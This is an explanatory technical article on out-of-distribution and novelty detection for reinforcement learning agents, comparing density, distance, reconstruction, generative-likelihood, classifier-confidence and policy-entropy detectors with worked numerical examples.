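# Novelty and out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning policies, compared with classical machine-learning detectors

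## What a novelty detector for a policy does and what counts as novelty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives a numerical reward for the result and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Engineers usually train it in a simulator or under a narrow range of conditions, then run it in less controlled conditions where, for example, a robot's joints wear and its cameras collect dirt. Training does not guarantee sensible behaviour there, and the agent's outputs may not show that anything is wrong. A novelty detector is a second program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when conditions stop resembling those of training.

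Two families of detector can do this job. Classical detectors come from statistics and general machine learning, and they do not use the link between an action and the state that follows it. RL-specific detectors use that link or parts of the agent, such as its learned model of the world.

### The agent, its policy and its environment

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing game that illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The spacecraft's *state* is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and one for each leg showing whether it touches the ground. At every step the agent picks one of four *actions*: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The simulator then computes the next state and gives a *reward*, which is high for a soft landing and low for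 a crash. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the trained rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*. A *transition* is one step of experience, made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. The sequence of transitions in a whole run is a *trajectory*, or *episode*.

An *observation* is what the agent receives. In LunarLander, it equals the state. A robot's camera captures less than the full state, because it shows only one side of a room and may blur it.

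The standard formal description is the Markov decision process:

$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

*S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. *P*(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*; these probabilities are the environment's *dynamics*. *R*(s, a) is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards, Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ). Much of the dispute about novelty is over whether *P* means the dynamics of the whole environment or only the part that the agent sampled in training.

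### From normal trajectories to an alarm

A detector learns from only normal data. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is because normal runs are easy to produce, while examples of what might go wrong are scarce and never cover every case.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe a typical routine for building a detector. They run the finished policy in its training environment, record the transitions and split them in two. They fit a model of normality to one part, in their case a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then compute the model's errors on the other part, the calibration data, and use those errors to set a threshold. A model usually makes smaller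 errors on the data it was fitted to than on new data, so a threshold set from the fitting data would be too low. The amount of normal data researchers collect varies widely. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses thirty trajectories of up to 500 steps, whereas Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, recorded 10,000 for each of their seven environments.

In deployment the detector gives each step *t* an anomaly score Sₜ and raises an alarm whenever

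$$S_t \ge h,$$

where *h* is the threshold. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, add a constraint on timing: the score for step *t* may use nothing later than the state at *t* + 1. A detector that scores transitions can therefore flag the effect of an action only after the action has had it.

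Detecting novelty is more complicated than watching the reward, but Müller and colleagues point out that a deployed agent often has no reward signal, because computing one may take human supervision. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) add in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that by the time the reward falls, it may be too late to recover.

How to respond to an alarm is a separate design problem. Zollicoffer and colleagues distinguish between halting the agent so that an operator can work out how to retrain it and letting the agent adapt its policy while it runs. Müller and colleagues also suggest switching to a more cautious policy or handing control to a human. All of these responses have drawbacks when the alarm is false, and people who receive many false alarms start to ignore them.

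### Why methods for images do not simply carry over

An image classifier receives its pictures from outside, and the label it gives one picture has no influence on the next. A policy helps to produce its own future inputs. The probability of a trajectory τ, which *Deep Anomaly Detection and Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes out in full, makes this visible:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

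The probability of a trajectory is a product to which each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment. What counts as "normal" data therefore depends on both. If the policy is retrained, a detector fitted on the old policy's trajectories may raise alarms even if the environment has not changed.

A small fault can also grow through the agent's own responses. Müller and colleagues imagine a robot that drives over a shelf because the shelf has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the robot, leaving it in a situation that is far from anything in training and that it largely caused itself. A sensor fault alone can have a similar effect. Danesh and Fern note that corrupted readings change the controller's actions, which in turn change the trajectory.

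Successive inputs also depend on one another. A lander high above the pad is still high above it one step later, so 500 steps of one descent carry much less information than 500 unrelated photographs. Many classical methods treat inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution, and Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that this discards context that accurate detection often depends on.

An image is plainly novel to a classifier if it shows something outside the classifier's finite list of classes. A policy has no such list, and several actions may be equally good in the same state, as Haider and colleagues observe, so no single correct answer could mark a situation as novel.

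### Competing definitions

Reinforcement learning has no classes by which to define "out-of-distribution" (OOD), so researchers had to decide what the term should mean, and in 2023 Haider and colleagues still found no common understanding of it in the field. Classical machine learning already had several related terms, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) counts five neighbouring tasks, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and OOD detection.

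For labelled data, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the labels, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given worse photographs of the same dogs. A semantic shift introduces new labels, as when the classifier is shown a horse.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They define a *sensory anomaly* as one that changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, and a *semantic anomaly* as one that changes the dynamics, P(s′ | s, a). They use "generalized" OOD detection to cover both. The application is by analogy, with dynamics taking the place of labels, but it matches Danesh and Fern's earlier distinction between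 sensor-injected and dynamics-injected anomalies.

Haider and colleagues had proposed a narrower definition, which reserves OOD for severe perturbations of the Markov decision process that shift its transition function, and excludes sensor noise. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no term for detecting sensor faults. Their example is a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice both spoils the camera image and makes the road slippery. Limiting OOD to severe perturbations raises another problem. Haider and colleagues expect no alarm when a perturbation is too minor to affect the policy's performance, but Müller and colleagues describe a car that may drive perfectly well past an emerging forest fire, which its operator would surely want to know about.

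Zollicoffer and colleagues define a *novelty* as a sudden, permanent change in observations or dynamics that arises after training and that nobody anticipated during it. One-off sensor or transition errors do not count. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* uses the term differently. It groups novelty detection with semantic anomaly detection, so a lasting change in appearance alone would not count. Permanence also works better as a rule for designing experiments than as a test for raising an alarm, because nobody can know at the first strange step whether the change will last.

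Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, define OOD for a single transition: it is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from the transition distribution encountered during training. The standard is what the agent experienced, which may be much less than what the environment contains. They accordingly separate *environment-based* OOD, where the dynamics have changed, from *state-based* OOD, where the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. Their working condition is

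$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta,$$

where T_t stands for the transitions experienced in training, s₂ for the state that actually follows, and δ for a tolerance. (For discrete states they replace the average with the most frequent outcome.) The condition has an odd side effect. If the training environment itself tosses a fair coin, each toss has an even chance of missing the expected outcome, and with a small δ the condition marks it as OOD although training was full of such tosses. Prashant and colleagues want this, because they regard a policy as uncertain where its actions barely affect the outcome. Anyone who takes OOD to mean "unlike the training data" will not.

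### Three cases

Consider a smudge on a robot's camera, a change in gravity, and a room that was always part of the building but that the policy never entered in training. Applied to these, the definitions come apart:

| Definition | Smudged camera | Changed gravity | Unvisited room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Sensory anomaly | Semantic anomaly | No anomaly |
| Haider and colleagues | Not OOD | OOD if severe | Not OOD |
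| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Novelty if permanent | Novelty if permanent and unanticipated | No change, but left open |
| Prashant and colleagues | Environment-based OOD | Environment-based OOD | State-based OOD |

The smudge is an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, who stress that it causes a series of systematic errors, whereas most tests inject random ones. "Sensory" here describes the cause of the novelty. A detector receives only observations and actions, so a smudge and altered physics can look alike to it, because both make the next observation differ from what would be expected from training.

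Gravity can change by degrees, and the size of the change is a poor guide to how much it harms a policy. Danesh and Fern raised gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5, about 7 per cent, for their simulated walking robots, and the average reward of one robot, HalfCheetah, fell from 2,821 to 2,037.

The hardest case to classify is a room that belongs to the training process but that the agent has never seen. Haider and colleagues want an alert whenever an agent meets a situation it has never seen, but their formal definition treats every sample from the training process as in-distribution, including this room. Nasvytis and colleagues' aim and definition conflict in the same way. Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose detector flagged the previously unseen back of a door, call such a flag technically correct but leave open whether it should count as novelty. Only Prashant and colleagues clearly count the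 room as novel.

OOD can mean anything unlike the agent's training data, and novelty can mean a lasting, unanticipated change that appears after training. An unfamiliar room is then OOD but not a novelty. This distinction matters in practice because the agent needs more training in the room, but nothing there needs repair. It also affects scoring, since a benchmark that labels only injected faults as anomalous will count an alarm in the room as a false positive. Some detectors would raise no alarm there anyway. In their paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues point out that an agent can enter an unfamiliar area where each transition remains perfectly predictable.

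### Three ways to measure a detector

Suppose that a detector scores ten steps of an episode and that a fault begins at step 6, the *onset*. The scores are invented.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | fault | fault | fault | fault | fault |
| Score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

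*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one. Five anomalous and five normal steps make 25 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order (anomalous step 6 scores 5, normal step 4 scores 6), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so, as Nasvytis and colleagues object, it gives no rule for when to raise an alarm. On trajectories, it can also be misleadingly high for a detector whose scores simply rise as an episode goes on.

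*FPR at 95% TPR*, the false-positive rate at a 95 per cent true-positive rate, is the share of normal steps wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. With only five anomalous steps, the detector must catch all five, which requires a threshold of 5. One normal step in five reaches that threshold, so the rate is 20 per cent, even though the AUROC is 0.96. Over a fault-free episode of 500 steps, a 20 per cent rate would produce 100 false flags, and even a 1 per cent rate would produce five. Nasvytis and colleagues apply a much stricter standard to one of their detectors, setting its threshold so that 1 per cent of fault-free *episodes* raise any alarm.

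*Detection delay* is the number of steps between the onset and the first alarm after it. If the calibration data gave a threshold of 8, the first alarm comes at step 8 and the delay is 2. A threshold of 6 cuts the delay to 1 but also causes a false alarm at step 4, which the delay doesn't count. A cautious operator would have stopped the robot at that alarm, before anything was wrong.

Papers also differ in how they count detection delay. With a threshold of 11, the detector in the example never fires. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues treat a miss as a detection at the last step of the trajectory, which gives a delay of 4 here. Nasvytis and colleagues use the full length of the episode as the delay, which gives 10. Zollicoffer and colleagues count delay only from the step when the novelty first becomes observable, so if the fault were an altered door that the agent reached at step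 8, an alarm at step 8 would have no delay.

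## Detectors based on density, distance and reconstruction

The oldest approach to novelty detection learns where normal data lie and flags whatever lies elsewhere. For a policy, the data are the states it visits in its training environment. Each state is a point in a space with one axis per reading, and a new state scores higher the further it lies from the region the training states occupy. Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation, autoencoders and deep generative models differ mainly in how they describe that region. In their usual form, all four are *marginal-state detectors*, which score each state without using the action taken in it or the states before it.

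### Mahalanobis distance

This method summarises the normal states by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The score is the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of normal spread:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible.

Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. They could be a lander's height and its speed of descent, suitably rescaled, under a policy that drops quickly from high up and brakes near the ground. With λ set to zero, the formula becomes

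$$D^2(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The point (1, 1) scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, and the point (1, −1) scores 3.8/0.19, or 20. Each coordinate of the second point is only one standard deviation from its mean, so separate limits on height and speed would miss it. If the data are Gaussian, about 59 per cent of normal states score higher than (1, 1), but only one in 22,000 scores higher than (1, −1). The point (−1, 1) also scores 20. For the lander, (1, −1) means high up and descending slowly, which is harmless, whereas (−1, 1) means close to the ground and falling fast. The distance measures only how unusual a state is, so an operator concerned with danger needs an additional measure.

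The method assumes that normal states form a single ellipse. If a policy steers left around an obstacle in half its runs and right in the other half, its states form two clusters. The mean lies between them, inside the obstacle, and a state there scores zero. LunarLander's two leg-contact readings do not fit an ellipse either, because they are always 0 or 1. If a reading never varied in training, a deviation of δ in it adds δ²/λ to the score, so the deviation's effect depends on λ, a constant chosen for numerical convenience.

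In image classification, researchers often compute the distance on a classifier's internal features, with a separate mean for each class. A policy has no classes, so in *OOD-RL-Bench* Mittag and colleagues apply the formula directly to the state. The formula is harder to apply to screens. Mittag and colleagues' paper on transition irreversibility uses a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout, with observations of 1,600 binary pixels. The covariance matrix then has about 1.28 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from thirty episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The paper therefore multiplies each observation by a fixed random matrix, which reduces the observation to 128 numbers and the covariance matrix to 8,256 distinct entries. Such a projection roughly preserves the distances between screens, but it gives the ball's pixels no more weight than any others, even though the game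 depends on the ball.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape. It stores the normal states x₁, …, xₙ, places a small bump (the kernel) on each, and averages the bumps. With the common choice of a Gaussian bump, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

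Here *d* is the number of coordinates and *h*, the bandwidth, is the width of the bumps. The anomaly score is −log(p̂(x) + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. Unlike the ellipse, this method handles the obstacle correctly, provided that *h* is small enough to keep the bumps from filling the gap between the two routes. If *h* is too small, however, new normal states fall between the bumps and cause false alarms.

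The number of coordinates limits the method more severely. Suppose normal states filled their range evenly, and a stored state counted as a neighbour only if it lay in a window a tenth as wide as the range in every coordinate. With LunarLander's eight coordinates, the window would cover one hundred-millionth of the space. *OOD-RL-Bench* fits its detectors on at most 15,000 states, so a new state would have at most 0.00015 neighbours on average. Real states cluster along the paths the policy takes, so the method can work on LunarLander, but the simulated robot Humanoid has 45 coordinates. The method is also slow, because it has to compare every new state with the stored ones. Even with only a sample of the normal states, Mittag and colleagues measured a median of 38 microseconds per step, compared with 0.04 for Mahalanobis distance.

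### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder *f* compresses a state into fewer numbers, and the decoder *g* tries to rebuild the state from them. Training on normal data minimises the same quantity that later serves as the anomaly score:

$$S(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The method relies on the compression working well for normal states and badly for others. For the two correlated coordinates, the simplest autoencoder keeps only their average and returns it in both places. It rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 2, so reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance both mark (1, −1) as the more unusual point. But because the network has learned that the coordinates are equal, it also rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, although that point is ten standard deviations out in both coordinates and has a squared Mahalanobis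 distance of 105.

Larger networks are harder to analyse, but Mittag and colleagues list the same weakness for them, since an expressive autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar inputs with little error. When the inputs are screens, the error is also summed over pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object. A Breakout screen without the ball might be easier to rebuild than a normal one.

### Likelihood under a deep generative model

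A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data, and many such models can give the probability density p(x) of a new input. Researchers hoped these models would be as flexible as kernel density estimation while handling inputs as large as photographs. They planned to train a model on normal inputs and flag any new input with a low density.

In a *normalizing flow*, the calculation is exact. The network is an invertible function *f* that maps an image *x* to a point *z* = f(x), and training shapes it so that the training images land where a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, is dense:

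$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes space around *x*.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using low likelihood to detect novel inputs can fail completely. They trained a flow model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types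 of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Part of the explanation is simple geometry. Under a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density of *x* is a constant minus x²/2. Data drawn from that Gaussian lose 0.5 on average, whereas data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 lose only 0.125. The narrower data are unlike the training data and yet more likely under the model, and the advantage accumulates over thousands of coordinates. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a general version for two distributions with equal means:

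$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

Here *p*\* is the distribution of the training data, *q* that of the unfamiliar data, and x₀ their shared mean. Where the log density curves downwards, a smaller covariance Σ_q makes the right-hand side positive. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, and the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. The paper acknowledges that the approximation is crude, and its proof that the gap persists for any choice of parameters covers only flows whose stretching term is the same for every image. In the ordinary Glow model, the house numbers' advantage came from that term, but a version trained with the term held constant still assigned the house numbers higher likelihood.

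In their follow-up tests, moving the pixels towards grey raised the likelihood of both sets of photographs, and images of a single uniform colour scored best, at 0.589 bits. Fog lowers contrast in a similar way, and a broken camera may return a blank frame. A likelihood detector monitoring a robot's camera could therefore rate foggy or blank images as more normal than a clear view.

This problem also affects low-dimensional states. If a Gaussian describes Humanoid's 45 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal states averages 45 and is almost never close to zero. If a fault froze every sensor at its average reading, the distance would be exactly zero, and an alarm triggered only by large distances would miss the fault.

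### Typical sets, likelihood ratios and what no detector can guarantee

One reply is to raise an alarm in both directions. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input lies in the model's *typical set*, the region where nearly all of the model's own samples fall. Roughly, an input is typical if

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon,$$

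where *H* is the average of −log p(x) over normal data. In the Humanoid example, the test accepts squared distances around 45 and flags both 0 and 200. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, likewise start from the observation that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may not coincide. The typicality test succeeded on many of the difficult image pairs, but for the same pair its success varied drastically from one generative model to another. It also cannot separate two sets of images that happen to have similar likelihoods.

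Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute this diagnosis. They argue that the model misestimates the density in places where it had no data. If hardly any CIFAR-10 photograph could be mistaken for a house number, the true CIFAR-10 density at a house number should be close to zero, and explaining why a high value there is an error doesn't require a theory of typical sets. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* gives a plausible mechanism for the error. Flows learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which differ little between sets of photographs, although changing the network's layers can make a flow rely more on the content of the image. Misestimation is compatible with the earlier diagnosis, because narrower data can score too high even under a perfect density,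 and a real network adds its own errors.

The other reply is to divide the density by a second one:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

The background model p₀ represents what images have in common regardless of subject, and a low ratio suggests novelty. Researchers commonly train p₀ on distorted copies of the normal images. If both models give a blank frame a high density, the ratio cancels this out. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method rather than a mere fix. This agrees with statistical theory in one respect, because a ratio of densities gives the best possible test between two known distributions. But p₀ must then represent the distribution of novel inputs, which nobody knows beforehand.

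A ratio detector's accuracy can depend heavily on its background model and on image brightness, which changes throughout the day for an outdoor robot. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested ratio detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers at nine levels of brightness. With blurred images for the background model, the AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 when the house numbers were much darker and 0.312 when they were much brighter. With random distortions instead of blurring, the AUROC was 0.050 at normal brightness, which means that the detector rated the CIFAR-10 image as more novel than the house number in about 95% of pairs.

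Zhang and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about which novelties are relevant, no detector can be guaranteed to perform better than chance. This applies to every method in this section, because for any detector one can construct a novelty that produces only inputs to which the detector gives low scores. A detector that works therefore relies on an assumption about what novelty will look like, even if its designer never stated one. Mahalanobis distance relies on novel states lying far from the mean, and an autoencoder relies on them breaking the relations between coordinates.

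As of 2026, deep generative likelihood is not included as a single-state detector in either of the comparisons by Mittag and colleagues, the larger of which covers fifteen detectors. The marginal-state methods they do include are Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation and an autoencoder.

### When every single state looks normal

Some faults in reinforcement learning come close to the worst case in that proof. Suppose a communication problem delays a lander's observations by five steps. Each observation is still a real state from a normal descent. A detector that scores states one at a time receives almost the same states as before, so the distribution of its scores is almost unchanged. If a fault leaves the distribution of single states exactly unchanged, any such detector has an AUROC of 0.5, and a better density estimate cannot raise it.

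A weakened actuator can be equally hard to notice. If a cart's motor normally adds 0.10 to its velocity with each push but now adds only 0.02, a push from 0.20 takes the cart to 0.22 instead of 0.30. Both velocities are common in training, so 0.22 looks normal unless one knows that the motor has just pushed.

Mittag and colleagues tested both kinds of fault, each in two environments. When given only states, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation and the autoencoder had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 for delays of up to ten steps, and between 0.42 and 0.51 when one particular action lost up to 80 per cent of its effect. Where the AUROC was below 0.5, faulty steps tended to look slightly more normal than fault-free ones, as the house numbers did. The delay test is somewhat artificial because the delay affected only the recording, and the policy still acted on up-to-date observations.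 A policy that acted on old observations would probably fly worse, and its states might eventually become unusual enough to detect.

### Giving the same methods transitions

In all of these formulas, *x* can be something other than a state. Mittag and colleagues note that it can also be a state–action pair or a whole transition (s, a, s′), written as one long vector. With a transition as input, a classical formula becomes an RL-specific detector, because its score depends on the link between an action and the state that follows.

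For Mahalanobis distance, basic algebra makes the effect exact. Leaving λ aside, the squared distance of a transition splits into two parts:

$$D^2(s,a,s') = D^2(s,a) + (s'-\hat s')^\top C^{-1}(s'-\hat s')$$

Here ŝ′ is the best linear prediction of the next state from the current state and action, and *C* is the covariance of that prediction's errors on normal data. Fitting one covariance matrix to transitions therefore also fits a simple dynamics model. After the weak push, the cart's velocity differs from its prediction by 0.08. If the standard deviation of this error is normally 0.01, the difference is eight standard deviations and adds 64 to the score.

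Adding the action can help even without the next state. Mittag and colleagues' paper on transition irreversibility includes a Mahalanobis detector for state–action pairs. On Breakout with a weakened action, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.42 for the state-only version. The two versions also estimate the covariance slightly differently, so the added action may not account for the whole gain. State–action pairs can also reveal a delay, because the policy chose the recorded action for a newer state than the one recorded with it.

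Delays remain difficult to detect even when the detector uses full transitions. The recorded states jump back several steps when the delay begins, but after that each pair of successive states is a real pair from a normal run. Only the action doesn't match the pair, and if the policy has been firing the same engine for ten steps, the action matches too.

The longer input also creates problems. A LunarLander transition has 20 numbers, including four for the action, and a Humanoid transition has 107, so kernel density estimation needs even more data. An autoencoder receives *s′* as part of its input and may copy it through the compression without learning how it depends on *s* and *a*. Mahalanobis distance captures only linear relationships, so it cannot fully represent how a lander's tilt changes the direction of its main engine's thrust.

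The first part of the split distance is also a problem because it responds to unfamiliar combinations of state and action whether or not the dynamics have changed. It therefore rises in a room the policy never entered in training. It also varies considerably in normal operation. For Humanoid, assuming Gaussian data, it averages 62 with a standard deviation of about 11, so a fault that adds 10 to the second part is easy to miss in the total. Leaving out the first part removes that variation and makes the detector a test of prediction error alone.

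## Confidence and uncertainty taken from a classifier, policy or value network

Every detector described so far needs a separately fitted model of normal data. The network being monitored may already hold similar information, because it was trained only on familiar inputs. A classifier outputs class probabilities, a policy outputs action probabilities, and many agents also have a value network, which estimates future reward. Researchers first tried using a network's own outputs to detect novel inputs with classifiers, and applying this method to agents creates new problems.

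### Classifier confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's largest softmax probability as a score. A low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against random noise. The score was much worse at detecting novel inputs close to the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was only 0.61 against weblogs.

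The ranking of inputs by top probability is more informative than the size of the probabilities. A handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent, yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 0.90 because genuine digits usually scored higher. Flagging only inputs below 50 per cent would have missed more than four in five of the noise images, so this score, like any other, needs a threshold set from calibration data.

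Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits, the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}$$

High energy suggests novelty. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same top probability as logits of 6 and 1, namely 0.993, but the energies are about −10 and −6. The two scores are related by

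$$\log\max_y p(y\mid x)=E(x)+\max_y f_y(x).$$

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

They then set a threshold that let through 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over six sets of unfamiliar images. On average, 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images also got through with softmax, compared with 33 per cent with energy. Switching from softmax to energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9 per cent, and lowered it on the house-number and texture sets.

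Liu and colleagues argue that energy works because it is aligned with the density of the inputs. The usual training objective doesn't guarantee this alignment, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not its probabilities, and therefore not the training loss. Fine-tuning can control the energy directly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of unrelated images, the share of unfamiliar images it accepted as familiar fell to 3.3 per cent. This fine-tuning requires examples of novel inputs, which a robot's designer may not have.

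### Why action probabilities are not class probabilities

A policy that chooses from a short list of actions often ends in the same softmax layer as a classifier. The natural counterpart to classifier confidence is then the *entropy* of its action distribution, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely:

$$H(\pi(s))=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

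A policy's action probabilities are a problematic measure of confidence because they are trained differently from a classifier's. If 70 per cent of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, a classifier minimises its loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning has no such target, so when two actions are equally good, a policy earns the same reward whether it splits them 50/50, 90/10 or 100/0.

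A detector that treats high policy entropy as a sign of novelty can rate a familiar state as far more novel than a strange one. For example, an agent with four actions may often steer around an obstacle where left and right work equally well, so its policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats, half of the maximum of 1.39, although the agent has met this state thousands of times. If a strange state happens to produce logits that put 99 per cent of the probability on one action and share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.07 nats.

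Some training methods do give the probabilities a definite meaning, though not the one a detector needs. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, with a weight α. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where *Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, bonuses included. An advantage of 4.6α for one action over another makes it 99 times as likely. Entropy therefore reflects how much the choice of action matters. High above the landing pad, one engine burst more or less may hardly matter, and the entropy will be high however often the lander has been there.

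Many policies have no useful entropy. Mittag and colleagues, in their paper on transition irreversibility, use deep Q-networks (DQN), which pick the action with the highest estimated value, and TD3, whose policies output a single continuous action. Their tests add random actions at a fixed rate, or noise of a fixed size, so the amount of randomness is the same in every state and carries no information about novelty. Neither this paper nor *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a detector based on policy entropy or on a value network, though both include disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models.

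### Policy entropy as a detector

The case for policy entropy is that an agent that acts well usually acts decisively, so its policy has low entropy. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that training should lower the entropy in states the agent meets and leave it higher elsewhere. The score needs no separate model or fitting and takes almost no computation.

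They tested it on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. In each of 40 repeats, they trained a policy on four levels for 2.5 million steps, then kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return. They collected familiar states from the four training levels and unfamiliar ones from new levels. For comparison, they fitted an autoencoder and two versions of a detector based on generative adversarial learning, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, to the familiar screens.

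| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |

Entropy fell during training, as expected, but the fully trained policy was the worst detector, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.76. The best was the policy after one update. This is hard to reconcile with the original reasoning, because that policy has had almost no chance to become decisive in familiar states, so its success must have another cause. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features and later discards those that don't help it collect reward. Using the best detector would also mean running an old snapshot alongside the deployed policy, and the snapshot's entropy doesn't measure the deployed policy's confidence.

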